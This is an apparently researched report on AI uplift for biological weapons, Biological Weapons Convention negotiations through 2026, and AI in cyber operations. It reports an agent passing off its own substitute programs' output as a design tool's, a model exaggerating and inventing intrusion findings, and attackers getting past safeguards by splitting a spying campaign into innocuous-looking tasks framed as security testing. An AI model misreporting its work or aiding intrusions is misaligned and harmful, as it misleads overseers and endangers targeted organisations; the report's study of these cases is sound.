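A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its policy requires them for any model that reaches a set level of dangerous ability, or that the company has not yet shown to be well below that level. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 under the second condition, because it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It said it might relax them if further tests showed that the model did not.

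Opus 4 clearly outperformed the company's previous model on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it differed in kind from anything they had tested. In a later account, Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons.

Anthropic had also run a controlled trial. People who used Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and people who used the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to a comparison of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards. These ratios compare scores for written work and don't measure the chances of making a weapon. They are reported without a statistical test, and Zhang and colleagues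 note that company trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants.

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, OpenAI said it expected its next models to reach the level it calls High. A model at that level could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI admitted that its assessments rested on hard-to-test assumptions and could not predict real misuse with certainty.

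On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and uses software on the user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called the classification precautionary. Its earlier models had come close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across it.

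The test results behind that decision were mixed. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat at least four fifths of the experts with doctorates. When asked to correct a faulty laboratory protocol in writing, every model scored below the expert median of 42%. But Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level biologists at this kind of troubleshooting.

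Seven outside specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse dangerous questions. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They said its mistakes could still set a partly experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

Each company said that it could no longer be sure its model was safe without extra protection. Neither claimed that a novice could make a biological weapon with its model. The companies' uncertainty is a reasonable basis for adding safeguards, but it makes the safeguards weak evidence of danger. Governments and commentators who cite them as proof that AI had reached some level of weapons capability claim more than the companies did.

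### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested whether novices could use the biological knowledge in AI models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology and gave them eight sets of problems, all done on a computer. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all at least 18 months old by December 2026. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

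Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for novices without it and 31.0% for experts. Experts scored higher than novices with AI on a test of general molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. The best model working alone scored 49.2% on that test, so novices with AI achieved only about half of what the model could.

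Some features of the study make its result less certain. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written questions, alternating between sessions with AI and sessions without. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer design and coding tasks. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. The experts had a short time limit, which makes it hard to conclude that novices with AI knew more than the experts did.

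AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people without it scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage. If they are right, much of the models' help on the other tasks was in finding the right source, which matters less for knowledge that is easy to look up.

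Nearly 90% of the participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Developers have since strengthened those safeguards, so this finding may be more out of date than the others.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of practical work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Most of these models were about a year and a half old by December 2026.

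Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. Both groups received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques. They had to pick their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

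*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it to 2.6 times the rate without AI.

The AI group did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks. In growing human cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%, though one significant result among several comparisons could be due to chance. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers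 tracked.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The AI models tested probably gave these participants a modest benefit, but they may have given none, and a very large benefit is improbable. The team chose this analysis after learning how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the main result.

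The trial was too small to answer its question because the work, with or without AI, was much harder than almost everyone had expected. The trial's designers had predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

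The earlier laboratory trials were even smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. The results of a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with five people in each group, favoured the AI group, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

### Why written tests and laboratory results diverge

Experts write the questions in a test like SecureBio's, and they describe each problem in technical language and include the relevant facts. But a novice with a failed experiment has to notice what matters and describe it. Forty per cent of the AI group at Active Site never showed a model a picture of their work. A novice is also less likely than an expert to recognise a wrong answer.

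Participants who exchanged more text with the models were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The AI group's faith in AI fell over the eight weeks, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a demonstration than from a description.

A second look at the data complicates this apparent support for the scholars who think tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose materials on a computer before doing the bench work. The original analysis had counted 56 people as making the right choice. Only 12 of them (about 21%) finished, so clumsy bench work looked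 like the main cause of failure.

According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people started lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. People who chose well may also have been better at lab work, so the others might not have done as well with good advice. Still, bad advice from the models caused some of the failures that had looked like a lack of skill, and developers can fix bad advice. The team found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and respond better to badly written questions.

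Other SecureBio scientists go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is an unreliable safeguard. The cell-growing results partly support this, since more than half of the novices without AI managed a task that many had thought required personal instruction.

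SecureBio contributed to much of this evidence, including the virology test, the computer-based study, the new analysis of the laboratory trial and part of OpenAI's testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the laboratory trial. These ties do not make the results wrong, and the trial's registered plan and blind judging protect well against bias. But the evidence would be stronger if more groups without such ties repeated the work.

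### Biological design tools

In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported working viruses whose entire genomes an AI model had generated. The viruses infect only bacteria. The team made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. The model, Evo, learns from genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Its developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data.

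The experiment showed that AI can design a whole virus, which is far more than a single protein. It is weaker evidence about weapons. The team had expert staff, began with a very small, well-studied virus, and could test hundreds of designs cheaply and safely. Someone designing a virus to harm people would have no comparable way to find the few designs that worked.

It is harder to say which of these tools deserve most attention, because there are more than a thousand and most have harmless uses. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools in 2025 and put 13 in their highest category of concern. Most of the 13 were fully open, so access controls would come too late for those versions. Companies that make DNA to order had to update their order-screening software because it missed some proteins that AI had redesigned.

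Biological design tools used to require skill in programming as well as biology, which kept most people from using them. AI agents are lowering that barrier. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a design tool in July 2025, the agent could not install or run it, so it wrote its own substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports that by 2026 agents could increasingly carry out some design work by themselves, and that experts could use agents to try far more designs than before.

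General-purpose models have also become good at biological design. In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The task was to learn from a small set of measurements what made some RNA sequences work better than others, and then design better ones. Dyno had already given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market. On both parts, Claude Mythos Preview's average score was higher than three quarters of theirs, but not higher than the best person's. Anthropic considers this ability necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological threats.

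### Tests of the 2026 models

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can significantly help a more capable group, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, create a new weapon far deadlier than COVID-19.

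The company ran trials for Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons. In one trial, they had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult but already published virus. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Model released | Number | Average critical failures |
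|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | April 2026 | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet. But no one produced a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two critical failures. The company had said that an average below 1.8 would worry it. The older Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6, perhaps because its group had four days instead of three to fit in the 16 hours, or perhaps by chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little here. The result in the last row is more striking, because the model did about as well alone as with a trained biologist.

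In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. More than a dozen specialists then questioned the model. They typically rated its help 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and none gave it a 4. Several found it most helpful in the subjects they knew least, although one pointed out that those are also the subjects in which people miss errors. The model's usual faults were proposing complicated plans and building on a user's bad idea without pointing out the flaws.

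Scores on written tests kept rising. Mythos Preview got 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

Anthropic has grown less sure of that conclusion with each stronger model. In June 2026 it called the same finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A few months later, it judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but still could not replace rare experts, a view it held "with some uncertainty". In about 16 months, the company had gone from being unable to rule out that its model could help people with basic training to saying that it could.

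Outsiders have little way to check such judgements. MCNAIR reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1 and found that the newest automated CB-2 test was from May 2026. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments. The request is fair, because a trial with ten or twelve people can rule out only very large effects, and the company that sells the model also decides what the result means.

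Other results from late 2026 also show wide knowledge but unreliable planning. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of ordinary genetic engineering, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (since updated), which produced a usable protocol on 27% of attempts. Given ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, it solved 36 at least once, but a user would still have to tell which attempts were usable. Failures usually came from skipping a check that an experienced biologist makes routinely, and seldom from missing basic knowledge, so some of what people call tacit knowledge affects written plans as well as lab work.

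No published laboratory trial has yet repeated Active Site's work with the models of 2026, although those are the models that people now use.

### From volunteers to real attackers

The volunteers in these studies worked legally, with pay, in safe, well-equipped rooms. An attacker would have to get materials without attracting attention and set up a laboratory, and Active Site's trial left out both steps. The trial also kept its tasks separate, so nobody had to carry one project from start to finish. These omissions probably make the novices look more capable than they would be in reality. Other features have the opposite effect. The volunteers had only eight weeks, worked alone and could not study at home, while a determined group could spend years and share the work.

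Rare successes are hard to measure in any trial. Suppose that AI raised a novice's chance of completing an attack from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. This tenfold increase would matter a great deal if enough people tried, but a group of 77 people with AI would still have about a 93% chance of containing no successes. Researchers therefore measure easier steps and have to guess how gains in those steps combine.

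Even a well-measured gain in skill doesn't translate directly into danger. Forecasters questioned for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would become about twice as likely. Their reasoning is broadly sound, because intent, materials and luck also matter, but the figure is a judgement that no experiment can check. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who spent years in biodefence, focuses on the gap between test scores and real risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

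Uplift also depends on the kind of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that researchers should report uplift separately for each skill level and should not directly compare results from written tests with those from laboratory work. A lone novice mostly gains information. A group can turn the same information into practical ability by pooling its members' skills. An employee of a legitimate laboratory already has access and permission, so a model's refusals do less to stop them. States gain least in relative terms, but a small improvement to a large programme could do more harm than a large improvement in a novice's abilities.

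The limited evidence on actual use points to trained people. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research, and it blocked the conversations. A company can only report what it notices on its own service, and research that could support a weapon does not prove that anyone wanted one. Nobody has yet published a controlled trial of how much AI helps such experienced scientists at the laboratory bench.

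## The Biological Weapons Convention talks, 2022 to December 2026

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have no scientific body to weigh evidence like this and no inspectors to investigate suspected violations. They have been negotiating over how to fill both gaps since 2022.

Members of the convention had previously tried to add verification from 1994, when they gave a group a mandate to negotiate, until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. They then made almost no progress on verification for 21 years. At their ninth review conference, in 2022, they created a working group open to every member to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures". They left the 1994 mandate in place, so states that still want the old protocol did not have to give it up.

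### Seven subjects and one rule

The working group covers seven subjects. The table gives the main proposals on each, taken from the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the group's chairman submitted that October. Delegates have since changed much of the wording.

| Subject | Main proposals in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Peaceful cooperation (Article X) | A cooperation mechanism with a steering group of 20 states and a voluntary fund |
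| Science and technology | An advisory mechanism; voluntary codes of conduct for scientists |
| Confidence-building and transparency | Training and better software for the yearly reports that members exchange |
| Compliance and verification | Another working group, to develop measures that might be legally binding |
| National implementation | Encouragement to update laws and name contact points |
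| Help for a member under attack (Article VII) | A database of equipment and experts that states could offer |
| Organisation and money | Seven staff instead of four; a five-year budget; further study of a permanent organisation |

The group works by consensus, so any member can block the report. Its chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, describes consensus as a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with, according to CBW Events, Richard Guthrie's reporting service. The rule makes some sense, because a verification system without Russia or the United States would be worth little. But it lets a state hold up one measure to win a concession on another.

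Even if members agreed to the whole package, verification would not come soon. The proposed verification group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference first.

### The science and technology mechanism

AI comes into these talks mainly through the plan for a science and technology mechanism. The October 2025 draft's recommendations on science refer to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI. But AI falls under all three subjects on which the mechanism would advise members: developments that pose a significant risk, developments that could help members carry out the treaty, and how governments regulate science.

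Delegates have heard a good deal about AI. The chairman cited recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature when he opened the August 2026 session. UNIDIR (the UN's disarmament research institute) and the convention's support unit had also held online briefings, including *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025), on biological design tools, and *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), on general-purpose models.

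The plan for an advisory body combines two models, and UNIDIR (2026) calls the result a hybrid model. The first is a body open to an expert from every country, which would make it hard for any government to complain of exclusion but might lead to very large meetings where little technical work gets done. The second is the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members serve in a personal capacity.

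The October 2025 draft proposed three kinds of expert body, none of which could make policy. Each member could send one expert to a Review Group, which would meet four days a year and write a broad first assessment. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 independent experts would then study the same topics over two three-day meetings and make recommendations. Temporary working groups of up to 15 people would handle narrow questions and could bring in outside specialists.

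States have argued about almost every part of this. Some wanted the experts to issue only consensus reports, although many of these states accepted that a report could set out conflicting opinions, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This matters for AI because specialists still disagree about how much a chatbot helps a novice in the laboratory, so a report that needed everyone's agreement would probably contain very little. Scientists from other advisory bodies told delegates in August 2026 that an open record of dissent is often more useful than consensus.

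States also disagreed about how often the experts should report. Some wanted a report every year, and others wanted reports only to the review conferences, which take place every five years. In August 2026 delegates agreed that the Review Group would report annually and that each review conference would receive a five-year compilation.

Even annual reports could be slow for AI. If a developer released a worrying model in April 2028, then under the October 2025 timetable the annual meeting of members could assign the topic that December. The experts would study it during 2029, and members would receive the report in December 2029, 20 months after the release. Anthropic changed its assessment of its own models in less time, about 16 months.

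A temporary working group might be faster, but delegates disagreed about who could create one. Some wanted only the review conferences to have this power, which could mean waiting years. The draft would instead let the mechanism's chair propose a group, which would go ahead if no member objected in writing and someone funded it. This would be quick without objections, but a single one would block a study of, for example, a particular country's AI models.

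Members also disagreed about how long the mechanism should last. The draft required each review conference to renew it, which would let a single state end it by withholding consent. Under the alternative, it would continue until a conference decided to close it, so a single state could prevent its closure.

### The quarrel over transfers

Importing countries want a way to challenge refused export licences under Article X, which promises the sharing of peaceful technology. Exporting countries want to keep the final decision. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that each state decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance, because there is no protocol or organisation to interpret it.

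Past review conferences have endorsed both positions. They said members should not use Article III, which bans helping others acquire biological weapons, to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes, and they also called for effective national export controls. The October 2025 draft quoted the two statements one after the other.

Guthrie reports that the talks cover this dispute under the heading "unilateral coercive measures", a term that also includes trade sanctions. In August 2026 India and Norway led a small group on the issue. Delegates accepted a paragraph on restrictions after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said, but left one of its two sub-paragraphs unresolved. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* also reports that transfer controls remained deeply contested while the science mechanism moved forward.

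AI gives exporters more reason to refuse a transfer and makes a refusal more harmful to importers, because the same protein design tool could help a poor country develop a vaccine for a local disease or help someone make a toxin more harmful. The transfer may also consist only of a file or a password. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI paper (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), notes that biotechnology's growth has increased the number of transfers under export controls, particularly of software and technology. Customs officers can stop a shipment of equipment at a port, but a government that wants to stop a design tool from spreading has to act before anyone publishes it.

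Private companies make many of these decisions without government involvement. When a company stops its model from answering certain questions about viruses, a scientist abroad loses access to knowledge much as if an official had refused a licence. But nobody has applied for a licence, so the scientist's government has no official refusal to contest in Geneva.

The proposed cooperation mechanism could make up for some of this by paying for training, equipment and access to new technology. States have also disagreed over its fund. India noted that states had moved from the compulsory contributions in the original plan to voluntary ones to reach consensus. In August 2026 the United States objected to accepting money from donors that are not member states, such as the European Union. The Netherlands replied that it would probably not contribute on its own if the EU could not.

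Disputes over export licences can also delay the first international advice on AI and biological weapons, because delegates treat the cooperation mechanism and the science mechanism as a pair. In August they reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would match. States that mainly want technology have little reason to approve the science mechanism before they are satisfied about cooperation.

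### President Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the plan to the COVID-19 pandemic, which he blamed on reckless experiments abroad. The announcement was unexpected because the United States had resisted verification proposals for more than two decades.

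Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who had attended BWC meetings for 29 years, waited for details before commenting. He notes in *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an essay on his website The Trench, that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that no fact sheet or background paper followed. The United States also submitted no working paper when the BWC working group met that December.

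American officials did explain the idea at a lunchtime side event in Geneva on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed several uses for AI:

- helping states fill in and improve their yearly reports
- flagging research that might be a problem
- monitoring supply chains
- detecting and investigating attacks
- screening orders for made-to-order DNA

He turned to verification only at the end of his speech, where he called for "new thinking" but did not mention AI. Officials from three other departments spoke mainly about uses such as drug development and threat modelling. When someone from a nongovernmental organisation asked how they would make sure that AI verification worked and kept states' confidence, the officials avoided the question.

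Zanders found the presentations heavy on AI but mostly introductory. He also found the setting odd, because he could remember only three earlier visits by an American secretary or under secretary of state, and each time the visitor had addressed the delegates in the official meeting.

Others saw an opportunity in Trump's proposal. According to Zanders, NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, was among the first organisations to respond with ideas about how AI might help. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Fluegel argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) that the technical details mattered less than the political signal. He agreed that AI could not close the verification gap, but thought that a president who wanted to promote American AI and be seen as a skilful diplomat might support the treaty if its members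 gave him a role he liked. Fluegel suggested supplying American AI tools to poorer members for medical research and reporting, which would also help the United States meet its commitments under Article X. He noted that Russia had called the proposal "brilliant".

Fluegel wrote this eleven days before the side event, and he was already worried that the opportunity was being lost. Later events mostly support Zanders. Russia blocked the annual meeting's agenda less than three months after praising the American idea. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the future verification group look only at Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

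Still, by February there was clear consensus that a verification group should exist, and the United States was arguing about its scope instead of opposing it outright. That is a real but modest change from 2001, and it would be hard to show that the speech caused it.

### What an AI system could check

The confidence-building reports, in which members describe their laboratories, vaccine plants, biodefence work, disease outbreaks and laws, would be the easiest material to check. Smith and colleagues explain that AI could turn these documents, some of them scanned forms, into a database. The AI could then flag a facility that appeared in one year's report but not the next, or a law that didn't match the regulation it cited. Nobody had yet used AI for this when they wrote.

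Because the reports are voluntary, coverage is incomplete. Of 189 members in mid-2025, 60 had reported every year since 2020, 76 had reported in some of those years, and 53 had sent nothing, including 35 that had never reported since the system began in 1987. Smith and colleagues attribute such gaps more to staff shortages and paperwork than to political resistance, so software that drafts the forms might bring in more reports. It would not stop a government from leaving out something it wanted to hide.

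Modern laboratories keep digital logs of who entered, which equipment ran and what is in stock, and drug manufacturers already use AI to spot unusual patterns in such data. Export licences are another source of data, and AI can help officials classify goods and sort applications. Fluegel adds that AI could search public information for hints of a secret programme.

Researchers in Hamburg are in the early stages of testing a more direct method on industrial production. Their AI model learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in a factory process and raises an alarm if it changes, which could mean that someone has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. UNIDIR also describes work in which VERTIC, a verification research group, and King's College London mapped the steps from acquiring an agent to making a weapon and listed what an outsider could observe at each step. They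 found that the existing confidence-building reports missed some of the important signs.

All of these methods look for anomalies, but legitimate biological work often looks the same as weapons work. False alarms would therefore be common and, because real violations are few, could easily outnumber the true ones.

Suppose an AI system monitors 5,000 laboratories, five of which hide weapons work. If it catches 80% of those five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would raise four true alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 93% of the flagged laboratories would be innocent. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about five false alarms and four true ones.

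These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Only a few secret biological weapons programmes are known, most of them from before laboratories kept digital records, so developers have little data to train or test a system on. A state that knew what the software checked for could also make its records look normal.

An alarm would be less of a problem if inspectors could visit the laboratory and check whether it was true. Without inspectors, a false alarm might remain an unanswered accusation and be impossible to tell from a true one.

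Secrecy is another obstacle. Laboratory logs can reveal a company's production methods or a country's defences against disease, and a central store of them would attract thieves and spies. The October 2025 draft requires that verification measures respect national security and intellectual property. The Hamburg project is trying to monitor a process without exposing its confidential details, and this may be the most useful part of the work if it succeeds.

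States would also have to trust both the data and the system. Smith and colleagues discuss distributed ledgers, shared records that show whether anyone has altered an entry but not whether it was true to begin with. On export licensing, they warn that outsiders could make an AI tool give wrong results by feeding it misleading examples. Russia would also be unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model's findings, and the United States would be unlikely to accept one based on a Chinese model's, especially if nobody could explain how the model had reached them.

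Smith and colleagues call AI verification largely untested. AI looks most useful for reducing paperwork and suggesting where to ask questions. To do more, it would need data from states and inspectors who can follow up, and states would have to agree to both first.

### The missed deadline and the last sessions

The 2022 review conference had urged the working group to finish by the end of 2025, when the treaty turned 50. The group met from 8 to 12 December and failed to agree on a report. The annual Meeting of States Parties was due to follow and last three days, but Russia blocked its agenda and it ended after one. Delegates spent the other two days working on the text. Guthrie observed at the time that a finished report would have put considerable pressure on states to hold a proper meeting, and that this pressure had gone. The meeting did settle the arrangements for further sessions in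 2026, according to its official report (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025).

If the group had finished on time, members could have called a special conference and set up the science mechanism before 2027.

The first session of 2026, in February, was slow. The chairman limited delegates to three minutes for a first comment on any paragraph and two for a second. He firmly rejected Russia's suggestion that this was only a "first reading" of the text, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). Delegates had been discussing versions of the text since August 2025.

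On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm in the full meeting wording they had already accepted in informal talks. The chairman ended the meeting early and told everyone to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious. Smaller groups then made better progress, and by the end of the week 93.5% of the text was marked either yellow (accepted informally) or green (confirmed in the full meeting).

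That figure makes the report look closer to completion than it was. Delegates accept each paragraph provisionally, and no state has to stand by any of them unless the delegates later accept the whole report. The remaining text also included some of the oldest disputes.

Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the talks. A week before the August session, ministers from Iran and Russia agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. The United States also had objections. It wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists, although China had already accepted weaker wording about them. It was also the only country that did not accept a compromise on how to balance geography and gender when choosing scientific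 experts.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 review conference, spoke on the last day of the August session, his last working day in Geneva. He remained optimistic but warned that without an agreement the whole process might implode, and that states would not repeat the work they had done.

The final session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. He told delegates that the treaty had no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He warned that AI and other advances were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain. "Technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it," he said (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological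 weapons threat*). He urged states to agree on the report that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money.

Delegates began the session without an agreed report and had until 11 December to finish it. The annual meeting of members, from 14 to 16 December, was due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

If the group adopts the report, the review conference can create the science and cooperation mechanisms, enlarge the staff and start the new talks on verification. The chairman wants decisions that the conference can put into effect immediately, because a plan that needs further negotiation could wait until 2032. In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a briefing for the Pugwash movement of scientists, Espona, Roul and colleagues (2026) argue that the treaty needs an institution, a verification regime and a way to review science. The package would provide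 the science review and part of the institution, but would only start negotiations on verification.

If the group fails, Guthrie finds it hard to see what the review conference could achieve, since many states would not want to pay for four more years of talks. Some individual delegates have talked of moving the work to a different forum, and Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The Protocol contains no promise to share technology, so states would not have to balance one mechanism against another. However, it bans only the use of weapons, so a scientific body under it could help investigate an attack but would have a weaker claim to study how AI might help someone develop a weapon.

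## AI in cyber operations and the UN cyber talks, 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from tests with volunteers. The evidence on cyber operations also includes real intrusions, which some of the companies involved have described in detail.

The table outlines the steps of a typical cyber operation and the changes seen in tests and incidents by late 2026.

| Step | What the attacker does | What AI has changed |
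|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Decides whom to attack and why | Little; people still chose the targets in the best-documented deliberate campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Maps the target's computers and services | Agents can survey many organisations at once |
| Finding a weakness | Looks for a software flaw or a careless setting | Models find flaws that people had missed for decades |
| Getting in | Exploits the flaw, or tricks an employee | Models write the code in hours, and convincing messages in almost any language |
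| Moving through the network | Uses stolen passwords to reach more valuable systems | Agents work out what each password opens and keep track for days |
| Reaching the goal | Steals, locks or destroys data | Models sort large amounts of stolen data by value |

An attacker who fails against one company can easily move on to the next. An agent that attacks thirty targets at once can therefore be worth using even if it fails against most of them, which is roughly what happened in 2025.

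### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. The company investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it found, and alerted the authorities and the organisations affected. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, among them technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful".

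The attackers' system divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers presented the whole job as a security test. A real security firm might have made many of the same requests, so the model had little information besides its users' claims to distinguish the attack from a real test.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People approved the main decisions, such as when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and which data to take. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of the model's work. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations per second.

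The model also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. Some passwords it reported didn't work, and some of its "discoveries" were already public. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders cannot check much of this account. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service, and it did not name the victims or publish its evidence against the Chinese group. It also benefits from a reputation for powerful models and watchful staff, though it had to admit that the attackers fooled its safeguards for a time.

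The group relied mostly on open-source programs that security firms use for testing, and wrote the software that let the model run them together. Export controls like those of the Wassenaar Arrangement would have done little to stop this, because the programs were already public and the group had no need to export the system it had built.

### Claude Mythos Preview

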